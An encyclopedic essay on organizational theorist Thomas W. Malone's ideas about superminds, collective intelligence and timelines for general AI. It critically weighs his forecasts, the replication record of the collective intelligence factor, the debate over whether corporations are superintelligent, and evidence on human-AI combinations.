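# Thomas W. Malone on general AI, superintelligence and the risks of AI

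## Who Malone is and what he means by a supermind

Thomas W. Malone (born 1952) is an American organizational theorist and a professor of management at the MIT Sloan School of Management. After earning a doctorate in psychology at Stanford, he worked as a research scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he helped design educational software and office information systems. He moved to MIT in 1983. According to his MIT Sloan faculty profile, his 1987 article predicted many of the developments in electronic business over the next 25 years, including online buying and selling. His book *The Future of Work* (2004) summarized two decades of research. In 2006 he founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, which studies how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. His book *Superminds*,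 published in May 2018, sets out most of his thinking about artificial intelligence.

Malone comes to AI from the study of organizations, and this shapes how he compares machines with people. He thinks groups, rather than lone individuals, have done almost everything that humans have achieved, so the usual comparison between one machine and one person in writing on advanced AI leaves out the main actor. His views on human-level machines and on superintelligence both rest on that premise and on a few definitions.

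### The definitions

Malone defined intelligence broadly as the ability to achieve goals when Guszcza and Schwartz (2019) of the consulting firm Deloitte interviewed him for an article also called *Superminds*. He distinguishes specialized intelligence, the ability to achieve specific goals in specific situations, from general intelligence, the ability to achieve many different goals in many different situations. His stock example of specialized intelligence is IBM's Watson, a program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play tic-tac-toe. A general AI would be a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, which Malone thought was many decades away when he wrote his book.

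The first chapter of Malone's *Superminds* (2018) defines a supermind as "a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent." Collective intelligence is the property that makes a group a supermind. For Malone, the individuals can be of any size. A coffee shop is a supermind made up of its staff, tables and machines and is also one member of the local coffee market, while a single barista's brain is a supermind of neurons. "Acting together" means only that the members' actions are connected, so they need not cooperate or want the same thing. Scientists competing for a prize on InnoCentive, which runs online problem-solving contests, act together in this sense because they are all working on the same problem.

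The word "seem" matters most in Malone's definition, because he holds that nobody can judge intelligence without assuming a goal, and that the observer supplies it. He imagines a bright, rebellious student who fills in the answer sheet of an intelligence test in the pattern of a flower. The student will get a terrible score because the examiner has assumed the wrong goal. The observer may even judge a group by a goal that no member holds. Each ice cream vendor in a city's parks wants profit and fewer rivals, but an official deciding how many permits to issue can rate all the trucks together on whether visitors find good ice cream at fair prices. A start-up that fails still counts as a supermind if it was trying to do something intelligent.

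Malone's definition of a supermind is broad. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that a supermind could consist only of computers, or of bees, ants or bacteria. In March 2024 he told Asian Management Insights that the global economy is one too. Pedestrians who avoid bumping into each other on a sidewalk briefly form one.

The broad definition gives analysts a common vocabulary. They can ask the same questions about a company, a market and a mixed team of people and software, and can ask which arrangement would suit a given problem. Other researchers have also used the term. *Superminds Test* (2026) applies it, along with the method of scoring groups on structured tasks, to societies of AI agents.

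The definition excludes very little. Four empty cups on the ground don't meet it, and neither do two strangers making coffee in different cities, but the sidewalk crowd does. Knowing that a group is a supermind therefore reveals almost nothing about how capable it is. Two observers can also agree on everything that happened in a market but disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they have different goals in mind. Nor does the definition require general intelligence, since the pedestrians qualify by doing only one thing. Showing that a supermind is smarter than a person, let alone superintelligent, requires a separate measure of ability.

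### Five ways to decide

Malone sorts superminds by how they make decisions, and in the Asian Management Insights interview he gave examples of each type.

In a hierarchy, the group delegates decisions to particular members. Malone's modern example is Google's search service, where algorithms make all the operational decisions about a user's query and people manage and train the algorithms. In a democracy, members vote. Computers make new versions practical, such as "liquid democracy", in which a person votes directly on some issues and gives a human or computer proxy their vote on others. In a market, the group's decision is the sum of many agreements between buyers and sellers, as in financial trading. A community, such as Wikipedia's editors, decides by informal consensus based on shared norms. The fifth type, the ecosystem, has no cooperative rule, and whoever has the most power gets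 what they want, as when countries compete in trade or war.

Real organizations mix these types of supermind. In a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry program of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, Malone described every company as a hierarchy that contains a labor market and several communities, and said that these sometimes conflict. For example, managers can order a change that stalls because the community of employees does not want it.

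He also explained there why the balance between types can shift. Hierarchies are common partly because they need less communication. Problems go up a few links and directions come down. A democracy has to inform everyone, collect everyone's opinion and count the results, which brings more knowledge to bear on a question but requires far more communication. By making communication easier, computers change which forms of organization are practical. Malone has focused on this effect of information technology for most of his career, which explains why he treats AI as one of several influences on organizations.

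Besides the five types of group, Malone lists five cognitive processes that any intelligent system needs, whether it is a person, a computer or a group: deciding what to do, creating options, sensing the world, remembering the past and learning. Sensing and remembering help the system create options and decide between them, and learning helps it do both better over time. Malone and his colleagues use the two lists together as a design tool. They have people take a problem and ask how each type of group might solve it, which process is weak, and what technology could help.

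### Computers in the group

The phrase "humans in the loop" usually describes a system in which computers do nearly everything and a few people stand by in case something goes wrong. Malone prefers to start with the human groups that already get things done and add computers to them. He calls this moving to "computers in the group".

Malone described to Guszcza and Schwartz four roles a computer can take in a supermind, in order of increasing autonomy. A tool, such as a word processor, does what its user tells it and little else. An assistant takes some initiative and may have information its user lacks. Malone agreed that one example is an insurance program that completes the simple cases and leaves the hard ones to a human underwriter. A peer does the same kind of work as the people around it. For example, Malone and Yiftach Nagar trained algorithms to predict the next play in American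 football games and let them trade in prediction markets alongside human forecasters.

The last role, manager, is the one that alarms people. Malone responds that police officers used to direct traffic at busy intersections, and now stoplights do that job and nobody minds. The example shows that people will take direction from a machine without feeling ruled by it, but it shows less about machines that manage in a fuller sense, because a stoplight follows a fixed schedule or a simple rule that people chose and can change. Malone's other examples go somewhat further. One is software that works out a sequence of tasks and routes each to the best-suited person. Another is Foldit, where people propose ways to fold protein molecules and the computer evaluates their proposals.

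In 2019 Malone said that computers in such groups would contribute specialized intelligence and people would contribute general intelligence. That description fitted the machines of the time. In 2024 he told Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT could hold intelligent conversations on "an amazing range of topics", which is hard to call specialized intelligence as he had defined it. But he had never claimed that computers would always be limited in this way, and in the 2019 interview he said he was frustrated with people who insist that computers will never be creative or socially skilled.

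He expects at least as much from what he calls hyperconnectivity, which means connecting people to each other and to computers at very large scale and in new ways. He pointed out that most of what people did with computers in 2019 was email, web browsing, word processing and social media, which involved little AI and consisted mainly of communication. He thinks AI gets the attention because people overestimate machines as intelligent as a person, which are easy to imagine but hard to build, and underestimate networks of billions of people, which were easier to build than they are to imagine.

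### The collective intelligence factor

The definition doesn't include a measure of ability, but Malone has tried to supply one, modeled on the IQ test, at least for small groups of people. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and a technique called factor analysis condenses that tendency into a single score. Woolley, Chabris, Malone and two colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, published in *Science* in 2010.

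They tested 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours; the second used 152 groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, collective moral judgments and negotiation over limited resources. The team chose them to cover a standard classification of tasks. Woolley explains in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that this classification has four kinds: generating ideas, choosing an answer, negotiating between conflicting interests and executing coordinated physical work. Each group then faced a harder test, which was a game of checkers against a computer in the first study and an architectural design problem in the second.

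A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor accounted for 18% and 20%. The usual figure for the first factor in individual intelligence tests is 30 to 50%. In the first study, a group's score on the factor also predicted how well it played checkers (a correlation of .52).

The 43% is less than it sounds, because with five tasks the first factor would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were uncorrelated. The average correlation between tasks was .28, which alone is enough to produce almost the whole figure: (1 + 4 × .28) / 5 = .42. When the team used a stricter method that excludes the variance specific to each task, the factor explained 31% and 35%.

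More surprisingly, the members' own intelligence mattered little. Across both studies, the factor correlated at .15 with the group's average intelligence, which therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in the factor, and at .19 with the intelligence of its most intelligent member. Social sensitivity, which the team measured by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes, had a stronger correlation of .26. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (–.41). Groups with more women scored higher (.23), largely because the women in the sample did better on the eyes test.

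These groups had at most five people and were observed for some hours. The data don't show whether a corporation or a market has a general factor of this kind.

Even for small groups, the finding is disputed. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analyzed six published samples and judged the support weak because the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first 2010 study, for example, the factor accounts for about half the variance in solving matrix puzzles but only about a tenth in brainstorming. They also suspected two statistical artifacts. One was from low effort, since a few groups that barely try will score badly on everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. The other was from the nested structure of the data, with individuals within groups. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective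 Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not show these artifacts, though they agreed that the measures needed improvement.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), which reviewed 19 samples covering 1,359 groups, is more awkward for Malone. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the collective factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent teams had partly or wholly failed. One team counted among the failures did find a strong first factor, at around 50% of the variance in one experiment, but attributed it to the members' individual intelligence. Across the studies that tried to predict performance on a separate task, the pooled correlation was .26 for the collective factor and .06 for average IQ. This favors Malone's side, though his collaborators had run all but one of the studies behind the .26 figure, and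 about 80% of the studies had too few groups to detect such effects reliably.

The proponents' fullest answer is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, again including Malone and Woolley. It combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor that predicts performance on other tasks. The way a group works together predicted the factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. The larger sample helps with the problem of small studies, but it doesn't replace a clean replication by people with no stake in the idea. Until there is one, the safest reading is that groups differ somewhat in all-round ability, for reasons that may or may not reduce to the abilities of their members.

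Collective intelligence now looks more complex than a single score. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analyzed data from 22 studies and 22 groups. A hierarchical model with three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fit the data better than the alternatives they tried. It fit best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn how to think together.

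## How far off Malone thinks human-level AI is

In May 2018 Malone wrote that, barring major societal disasters, human-level AI would very likely appear someday, "but probably not until quite a few decades in the future." This was in *How Human-Computer 'Superminds' Are Redefining the Future of Work*, an adaptation of his book in MIT Sloan Management Review. Baskin, who interviewed him that month for *In 'Superminds,' an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs*, paraphrased his view as "many decades away." Malone named no year, but he also doubted confident predictions that human-level AI would come within a couple of decades, so he presumably meant some time after about 2040.

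Malone wrote that until general AI arrives, every use of computers will have to involve people in some way, because people develop the software, decide which program to use and deal with whatever goes wrong. His plan for that period is to form groups in which people contribute general intelligence and machines contribute specialized skills.

### Why he expected a long wait

Malone's main reason was that every AI program of the time could do only one kind of thing. Google's search engine could find news articles about baseball games but couldn't write one about a Little League game. A Tesla could more or less drive itself but couldn't pick up a box from a warehouse shelf. Other programs could do those jobs, but a person had to write each program and choose when to run it, so people still supplied the general intelligence.

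Malone compared computers with a five-year-old. No single computer in 2018 could talk sensibly about as many topics as an ordinary child of that age, who can also walk, pick up oddly shaped objects and recognize when people are happy, sad or angry. He was clearly comparing their range of abilities, since computers would beat a five-year-old at chess or *Jeopardy!*. But the comparison combines conversation, which a program can learn from text, with walking and handling objects, which require a body.

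The comparison also describes only where machines stood in 2018. To conclude that human-level AI was "quite a few decades" away, Malone has to assume that the gap would close slowly. His other two reasons don't really support that assumption, because they are about the people who expected the gap to close quickly.

Malone points out that computers as smart as people, which are common in science fiction, are easier to imagine than to build. That may explain some of the excitement about AI. But nearly everything is easier to imagine than to build, including things engineers built within a few years, so his point doesn't help us judge whether human-level AI is ten years away or fifty.

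The other is the poor record of past forecasts. Malone wrote that "general AI has seemed about 20 years away for the last 60 years." He relied on Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Malone reported a "strong tendency" among experts and non-experts to place general AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

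Of the 62 expert forecasts Armstrong and Sotala examined, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). This was the most common range, but nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts lay outside it, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range.

Armstrong and Sotala also wrongly concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and explained that the codes he had used for the data were misunderstood. Malone cited the study two years later without mentioning the correction. If the mistake affected who counted as an expert, the split between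 21 and 13 is unreliable, though the total of 34 out of 95 would stay the same.

More importantly, a bad forecasting record doesn't favor a late date. Only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed by 2012, and the dates for the other 80 hadn't passed yet. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any date for AI, which counts against "quite a few decades" as well as "twenty years". They also explained that expertise helps so little here because experts forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody, including Malone, gets that feedback when predicting a machine that has never existed.

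### What general AI would be made of

In *Superminds*, Malone wrote that general AI would very likely combine many specialized forms of reasoning to produce general intelligence. He took the idea from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who called it the "society of mind", in which many small agents, none of them very intelligent alone, interact to form an intelligent system.

Malone's example is IBM's Watson playing *Jeopardy!*. Watson used thousands of small programs, or agents, many of them running in parallel on different processors, and no single agent could have played competitively. One clue was "President under whom the US gave full recognition to Communist China." Some agents proposed the names of US presidents. Others searched encyclopedias and similar references for "US", "recognition" and "Communist China", then combined what they found with common-sense knowledge to propose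 more answers, which Malone thinks probably included Chinese and American officials involved in the announcement. Many agents then evaluated different kinds of evidence, and each in effect voted for the answers its evidence best supported. The answer with the highest confidence was Jimmy Carter, which is correct.

In Malone's terms, this is close to a democracy of programs inside one machine. But a society of specialists may not be enough to make a system general. Watson had thousands of agents and still couldn't play tic-tac-toe, because all of them worked on trivia questions. Adding more specialists would not have made it general unless it could also work out what kind of problem it had and which specialists to use, a job that people did in 2018.

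Malone argued that long before general AI exists, we could build societies of mind that include both people and programs, and that some members might not know or care which of the others were human.

### From GPT-3 to "We Must Act Now"

Malone's forecast became firmer in 2020 and later became less prominent. That December he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a brief for an MIT task force, with Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Robert Laubacher of his own center. They put human-level AI "at least many decades away" (Malone, Rus and Laubacher, 2020). They again cited Armstrong and Sotala, now describing 20 years as the average prediction, although the study had reported the most common range. They allowed that a 20-year forecast could be right this time but thought it "very unlikely", which is stronger than the skepticism Malone had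 expressed in 2018.

The brief contains a better argument for a long wait than any of the three from 2018. Malone and colleagues described machine learning as "function fitting", in which the system adjusts a mathematical function until it reproduces the patterns in its training data. They argued that a program can translate English into French this way without understanding what anyone is saying, or recognize a beach without understanding what a beach is. To cope with the real world, they wrote, machines would have to get beyond pattern recognition and represent objects and their relationships, and adding formal logic might help. If they were right that machines need this, general AI required a new idea as well as more computing power, and Armstrong and Sotala had warned that nobody can predict when a new idea will come.

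Yet the same brief described GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had introduced that summer, as a step toward general AI because it could perform a wide range of tasks without explicit training for them. That is hard to reconcile with the brief's claim that even the most advanced AI could do only very specific tasks. In January 2021 Malone nevertheless told MIT News' *3 Questions* that AI programs had "only specialized intelligence".

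GPT-3 didn't fit the society of mind very well either. It was a single network with 175 billion parameters, trained on roughly 500 billion words to predict which words come next, and nobody had assembled it from specialists. Malone's prediction could still hold on a looser reading, because he counts a brain as a supermind of neurons and a large artificial network could qualify too. But the prediction would then have been true of almost any large network, so it couldn't have helped researchers choose an approach. Developers now also connect models into teams, which looks more like Minsky's idea, but each model in such a team is already a generalist.

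In 2018 Malone said that no computer could converse about a huge range of topics as well as a five-year-old. By 2024 he had accepted that ChatGPT could converse about a huge range of topics. He gave Asian Management Insights no new date for general AI, but he gave a different reason for keeping people involved. He said people will probably still want to set computers' goals and judge the results by human values, however much computers can accomplish. This reason would still apply if machines had general intelligence, whereas his 2018 reason was that they lacked it.

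In his podcast with MIT CSAIL Alliances, recorded after ChatGPT appeared, Malone compared generative AI to the internet in 1999. He thought both were good technologies in a hype cycle, with people exaggerating the benefits and especially how soon they would arrive. He said almost everything people in 1999 expected the following year did eventually happen, but it took another 10 or even 20 years to become a big deal. He explained that people need time to learn new skills, many don't want to go first, and organizations are hard to change. He was already hearing from some companies that the technology wasn't working for them and from others that they used ChatGPT for everything.

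If 2023 was generative AI's 1999, the large effects would come between about 2033 and 2043. This is an estimate of how long people will take to use a technology they already have. The 2018 forecast, however, was about when a machine with general intelligence would exist, so slow adoption by businesses wouldn't make it right.

Malone has also changed how he describes the machines. In 2018 he placed computers below a small child on a single scale of general intelligence. In an undated interview for MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight*, he said that today's AI systems can usefully be viewed as a new "species" of intelligence, better than humans at some things and worse at others. A separate species doesn't have one place on that scale, so we can't tell from this remark how close he thinks AI is to human level, but it suggests that he sees today's systems as more than programs that each do one job.

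In July 2026 Malone signed a public statement, "We Must Act Now". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek organized it with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates (*We Must Act Now*, 2026). Ethier named Malone as one of four from MIT Sloan (*Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, 2026).

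The four-sentence statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories add that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand these effects and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

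The first sentence gives no date for general AI. "Radically more powerful" needn't mean human-level, and "may" commits the signatories to very little. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, the organizers won broad agreement by keeping the text tight and vague. Even John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who ridiculed the call to act, granted that AI might have big effects. Someone who still thought human-level AI was thirty years off could have signed. The statement is also compatible with the 1999 comparison, since 20 years would be a very short time for an industrial revolution. Its emphasis does differ from Malone's in 2018, when he told Baskin that the media had made human-level AI seem closer than it was.

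Malone did not withdraw or revise the 2018 forecast in any of these later remarks. He may have done so elsewhere. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Recent Press* lists many other items, including a September 2023 interview with him in Mind and Iron and a January 2025 New York Observer article about which of two models was closer to AGI.

### The forecast against the machines of 2026

By late 2026, the claim that AI is only specialized was no longer true. A single model can now write software, do research-level mathematics and complete paid freelance work. Some of this work needs more than the pattern recognition that Malone and his co-authors described in 2020.

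An AI can attempt many kinds of work without doing them well. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the score is no guide to what they can do.

Malone could still argue that no machine matches skilled people across the board. But he can't call the machines specialized, because a model that takes on many kinds of work is a generalist, even if it isn't good enough at some of them yet. His comparison with a child no longer holds for conversation. This evidence doesn't settle whether it holds for physical abilities, since a model can write software or prove a theorem without walking or picking anything up.

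His other two reasons haven't held up well either. Building a machine that could converse on a vast range of topics was harder than imagining one, but developers did it within about five years of his writing that no computer could. He also cited the record of failed forecasts, but the people who in 2018 expected general AI in 15 to 25 years were predicting it for 2033–2043. Those dates haven't arrived yet, and their forecasts now look more plausible than his.

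Malone's date could still prove right if the last part of the work is by far the hardest. But in less than a decade, the field went from programs that each did one task to models that do many. Anyone who still expects human-level AI to take several decades has to explain why progress would now slow down.

Malone's claim that adoption takes years holds up better. A company that uses a model whose work falls just short of its standards needs people to check that work and has to reorganize jobs around the checking, which is the slow kind of change he described in the podcast. But the comparison with 1999 may overstate the delay. Much of the internet's value depended on millions of people learning to do things in a new way, whereas a client who already buys finished projects from freelancers could buy one from an AI agent without changing much.

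## The claim that superintelligent groups already exist

A corporation or a country can do things that no person could do alone, so if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, some groups may already be superintelligent. Malone supplies most of the material for this argument, but the word he uses is "smarter", and neither passage cited here calls a present-day group superintelligent. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's online description of *Superminds* says that groups of people "can be far smarter" than individual humans. In the magazine adaptation of the book, excerpted in the blog post *Learned a lot working on this book adaptation* (2018), he describes collective intelligence as an ability to do things that a group's members couldn't have done alone. He then predicts superminds of people and machines "smarter than any groups or individuals our planet has ever known."

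Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a November 2025 talk that "superintelligence is already all around us," according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He reasoned that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individuals lack. Malone uses nearly the same test for collective intelligence, so the two men largely agree about the groups, though Weyl uses a stronger word for them.

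A group can pass the test without being superintelligent. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one can. No therapist could see that many alone, but the group needn't be any smarter than a single therapist.

Weyl also means something different by intelligence. He cares less about whether a system completes a task as a person would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information according to its internal logic. He compared this to the Gaia hypothesis, which treats all living things and their environment as one self-regulating system. A religion could regulate itself well for centuries and still be poor at solving problems, so some groups could be superintelligent in Weyl's sense even if none are in the usual sense.

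### The argument in premises

A better argument for the same conclusion combines Malone's definition of intelligence with the usual definition of superintelligence:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Corporations and nations achieve goals in many fields that no single person could achieve.
3. Anything that far exceeds every person in nearly all fields is superintelligent.
4. Therefore, some corporations and nations are already superintelligent.

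This is an inference from Malone's framework, and he shouldn't be held to it. It is also invalid, because exceeding people in many fields doesn't imply exceeding them in nearly all fields. To reach the conclusion, a defender would have to show that some corporations or nations far exceed every person in nearly all fields, which is much harder.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals also causes some trouble, because a construction company can build a bridge partly thanks to its cranes, money and permits, which aren't forms of thinking. The fair comparison is how well the company and a single engineer can each design the bridge.

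### Where Bostrom sets the bar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, had already excluded companies in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He said companies and the scientific community don't qualify because they aren't intellects and because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

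The point about intellects is weak, since Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could be a set of networked computers and didn't explain there why networked people are different. The point about conversation is better, but a company can get around it by appointing a spokesperson. More generally, a group that knows who its best member is can match that person by giving them the task, but a superintelligence has to be far better than anyone.

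It therefore matters how high the standard is. The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as requiring an agent "as good or better" than humans at just about every skill, including composing music and social manipulation. He thought organizations didn't meet this standard because they are less versatile than people. But a large country has excellent composers and manipulators as well as engineers, so it might well meet it. Anyone who calls existing groups superintelligent would do better to defend Muehlhauser's standard than Bostrom's.

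*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at problems it can break into parts and work on in parallel. It improves with more members or better organization. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things other animals can't.

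Corporations come closest to the collective form, but Bostrom's text excludes them from that too. He writes that any present-day collective intelligence would need "a very great degree of enhancement" to qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform every current group across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the same interpretation.

Bostrom ties the threshold for superintelligence to what groups could do in the early 21st century, and he grants that humanity today could be seen as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. No organization of his own time could have met his threshold, however capable it was. His exclusion therefore doesn't tell us whether corporations far exceed individuals. To judge that, we have to look at what groups do well and badly.

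### Airliners and chess moves

Groups have the clearest advantage on tasks that people can divide. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, grants that Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says the same of SpaceX and rockets. One person can specialize in engines, another in aerodynamics and another in electronics, and nobody could be that good at all of them. Miles adds that being superhuman in one domain isn't enough for superintelligence, since a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

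Groups also tend to outperform individuals in laboratory studies. Among the studies AI Impacts surveyed, Shaw (1932) found that groups of four solved logic and word problems much more often than individuals, and that on the hardest problems, most of the suggestions that other members rejected were wrong. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups beat individuals at a game like Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because each word in a new crossword restricts all the words that cross it.

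These experiments mostly compared groups with ordinary individuals, but the argument requires groups that outperform the best individual. Malone's collective intelligence factor doesn't support the argument either, since it shows only that groups differ from each other in general ability.

Choosing a chess move is much harder to divide among many people. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. If large groups were far better than every individual at this kind of thinking, the crowd should have won easily.

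One game can't prove much, and Kasparov apparently read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. The crowd also played well. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen (2007) quotes Kasparov calling it "the greatest game in the history of chess", which he is unlikely to have said about a game against an average amateur. So the crowd was probably much better than its typical member, though not as good as the best human. Voting is also only one of the ways Malone's superminds decide, and the crowd might have played better with another method, but it would have had to play much better to count as superintelligent.

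Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like a board game than like aircraft design. He says corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. He doesn't measure this, but it would explain why share prices often rise when companies drop policies that outsiders had long considered mistakes.

Miles uses a simple model to show why adding people helps less and less with tasks like these. Each person proposes one idea, and the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The group then uses the best idea. He reports that the average best idea scores about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Those figures are too low for the curve he describes, which should give about 111, 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, since going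 from a hundred people to a thousand adds only 15 points, and the best idea from even seven billion people would score only about 228.

The model still overestimates groups. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, though colleagues tend to think of similar things, and that the group always recognizes the best idea. Miles's counterexample is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A company of Go players would probably have rejected it even if someone had suggested it.

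A corporation can far outperform any individual on work that it can divide and check, but probably not on work that depends on one person understanding the whole problem. Such work includes much of strategy and some creative work, so the claim that existing groups far outperform every person in nearly all fields is probably false.

### The objection from speed and quality

Even where corporations are superhuman, they may be a poor guide to superintelligent machines. Bostrom made an early version of this objection with his remark about real-time conversation, and Yudkowsky developed it. In Arbital's wording, "speed does not parallelize". A thousand employees can read a thousand documents at once, but they can't work through a chain of reasoning a thousand times faster when each step depends on the one before.

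Miles explains this with the difference between throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, and latency, the time one piece of work takes. Mailing a disk full of data has high throughput, but the first file takes days to arrive. Corporations likewise get through a great deal of thinking but react slowly, because every decision has to pass through human brains, usually several. A machine could have both high throughput and fast reactions.

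The objection about quality is that people in a company have to communicate through speech and writing, while a machine could put far more computing power into one mind with fast internal connections. The machine could also improve the basic algorithms it thinks with, whereas a company can train and reorganize its staff but can't redesign their brains.

Defenders of the corporate comparison have a partial answer on speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can respond at once because the company spent months or years working out its procedures and incentives. A group can therefore react quickly to events it has foreseen, but not to a new kind of event. On quality, a commenter on the AISafety.info article suggested that the organizational structure corporations have evolved might make them superintelligent in ways that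 adding more people would not. Good organization does help people find errors and combine knowledge, but the suggestion remains only a possibility until someone identifies such a company.

The best reply is that the objection assumes groups made up only of people. For simplicity, Miles leaves out corporations that use AI, but Malone's superminds include computers. A trading firm whose software places orders in microseconds is much faster than any trader, and a Go team that includes AlphaGo can play move 37. Machines can therefore give a group the speed and quality that its human members lack.

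But if AlphaGo chooses the moves, the team is superhuman at Go because AlphaGo is, and the people may add nothing. To show that the group itself is smarter, a defender of the claim has to show that people and machines together do better than the machines would alone.

### Whether people and computers do better together

Malone has made this claim more strongly in some places than in others. In slides for a talk, Malone (2018) put it as a research question: "How can we create more intelligent human-computer groups?" In the excerpt from *Superminds* in an MIT magazine, he says that people and computers together can act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has. One good example would prove this, since it is a claim about what is possible. Malone also wrote that such groups, when connected in the right ways, "can often get closer to perfect intelligence than either could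 alone." The word "often" makes this a claim about what usually happens, which researchers can test.

Malone later helped to test this claim. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The team looked for human-AI synergy, in which the combination outperforms the better of the two alone.

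On average, combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Both results can hold because AI can improve a person's performance even when the AI alone would do better still. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

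Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing text. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not clearly different from zero. That estimate is uncertain because only about a tenth of the effects came from creative tasks.

Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI or themselves.

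This is strong evidence against "often", at least for the kind of combination researchers had been testing. It is weaker evidence against Malone's larger claim, which was about whole organizations, because most of the experiments gave one person advice from one program about one decision. The studies also came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them used modern language models. And the comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because the better of two measured scores will sometimes be high partly by luck.

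Malone accepted that he had not expected this result. He told MIT CSAIL Alliances that his center had expected to get large gains easily by combining people and computers, but that doing so had turned out to be "a lot harder than I thought". He said it was too early to call the approach a bad idea, because some combinations are "amazingly powerful", and that the field needs new theories about when and how to combine them. He also said that it is surprisingly hard to judge the quality of things like advertising copy and short stories, which may be one reason there is so little evidence on creative tasks.

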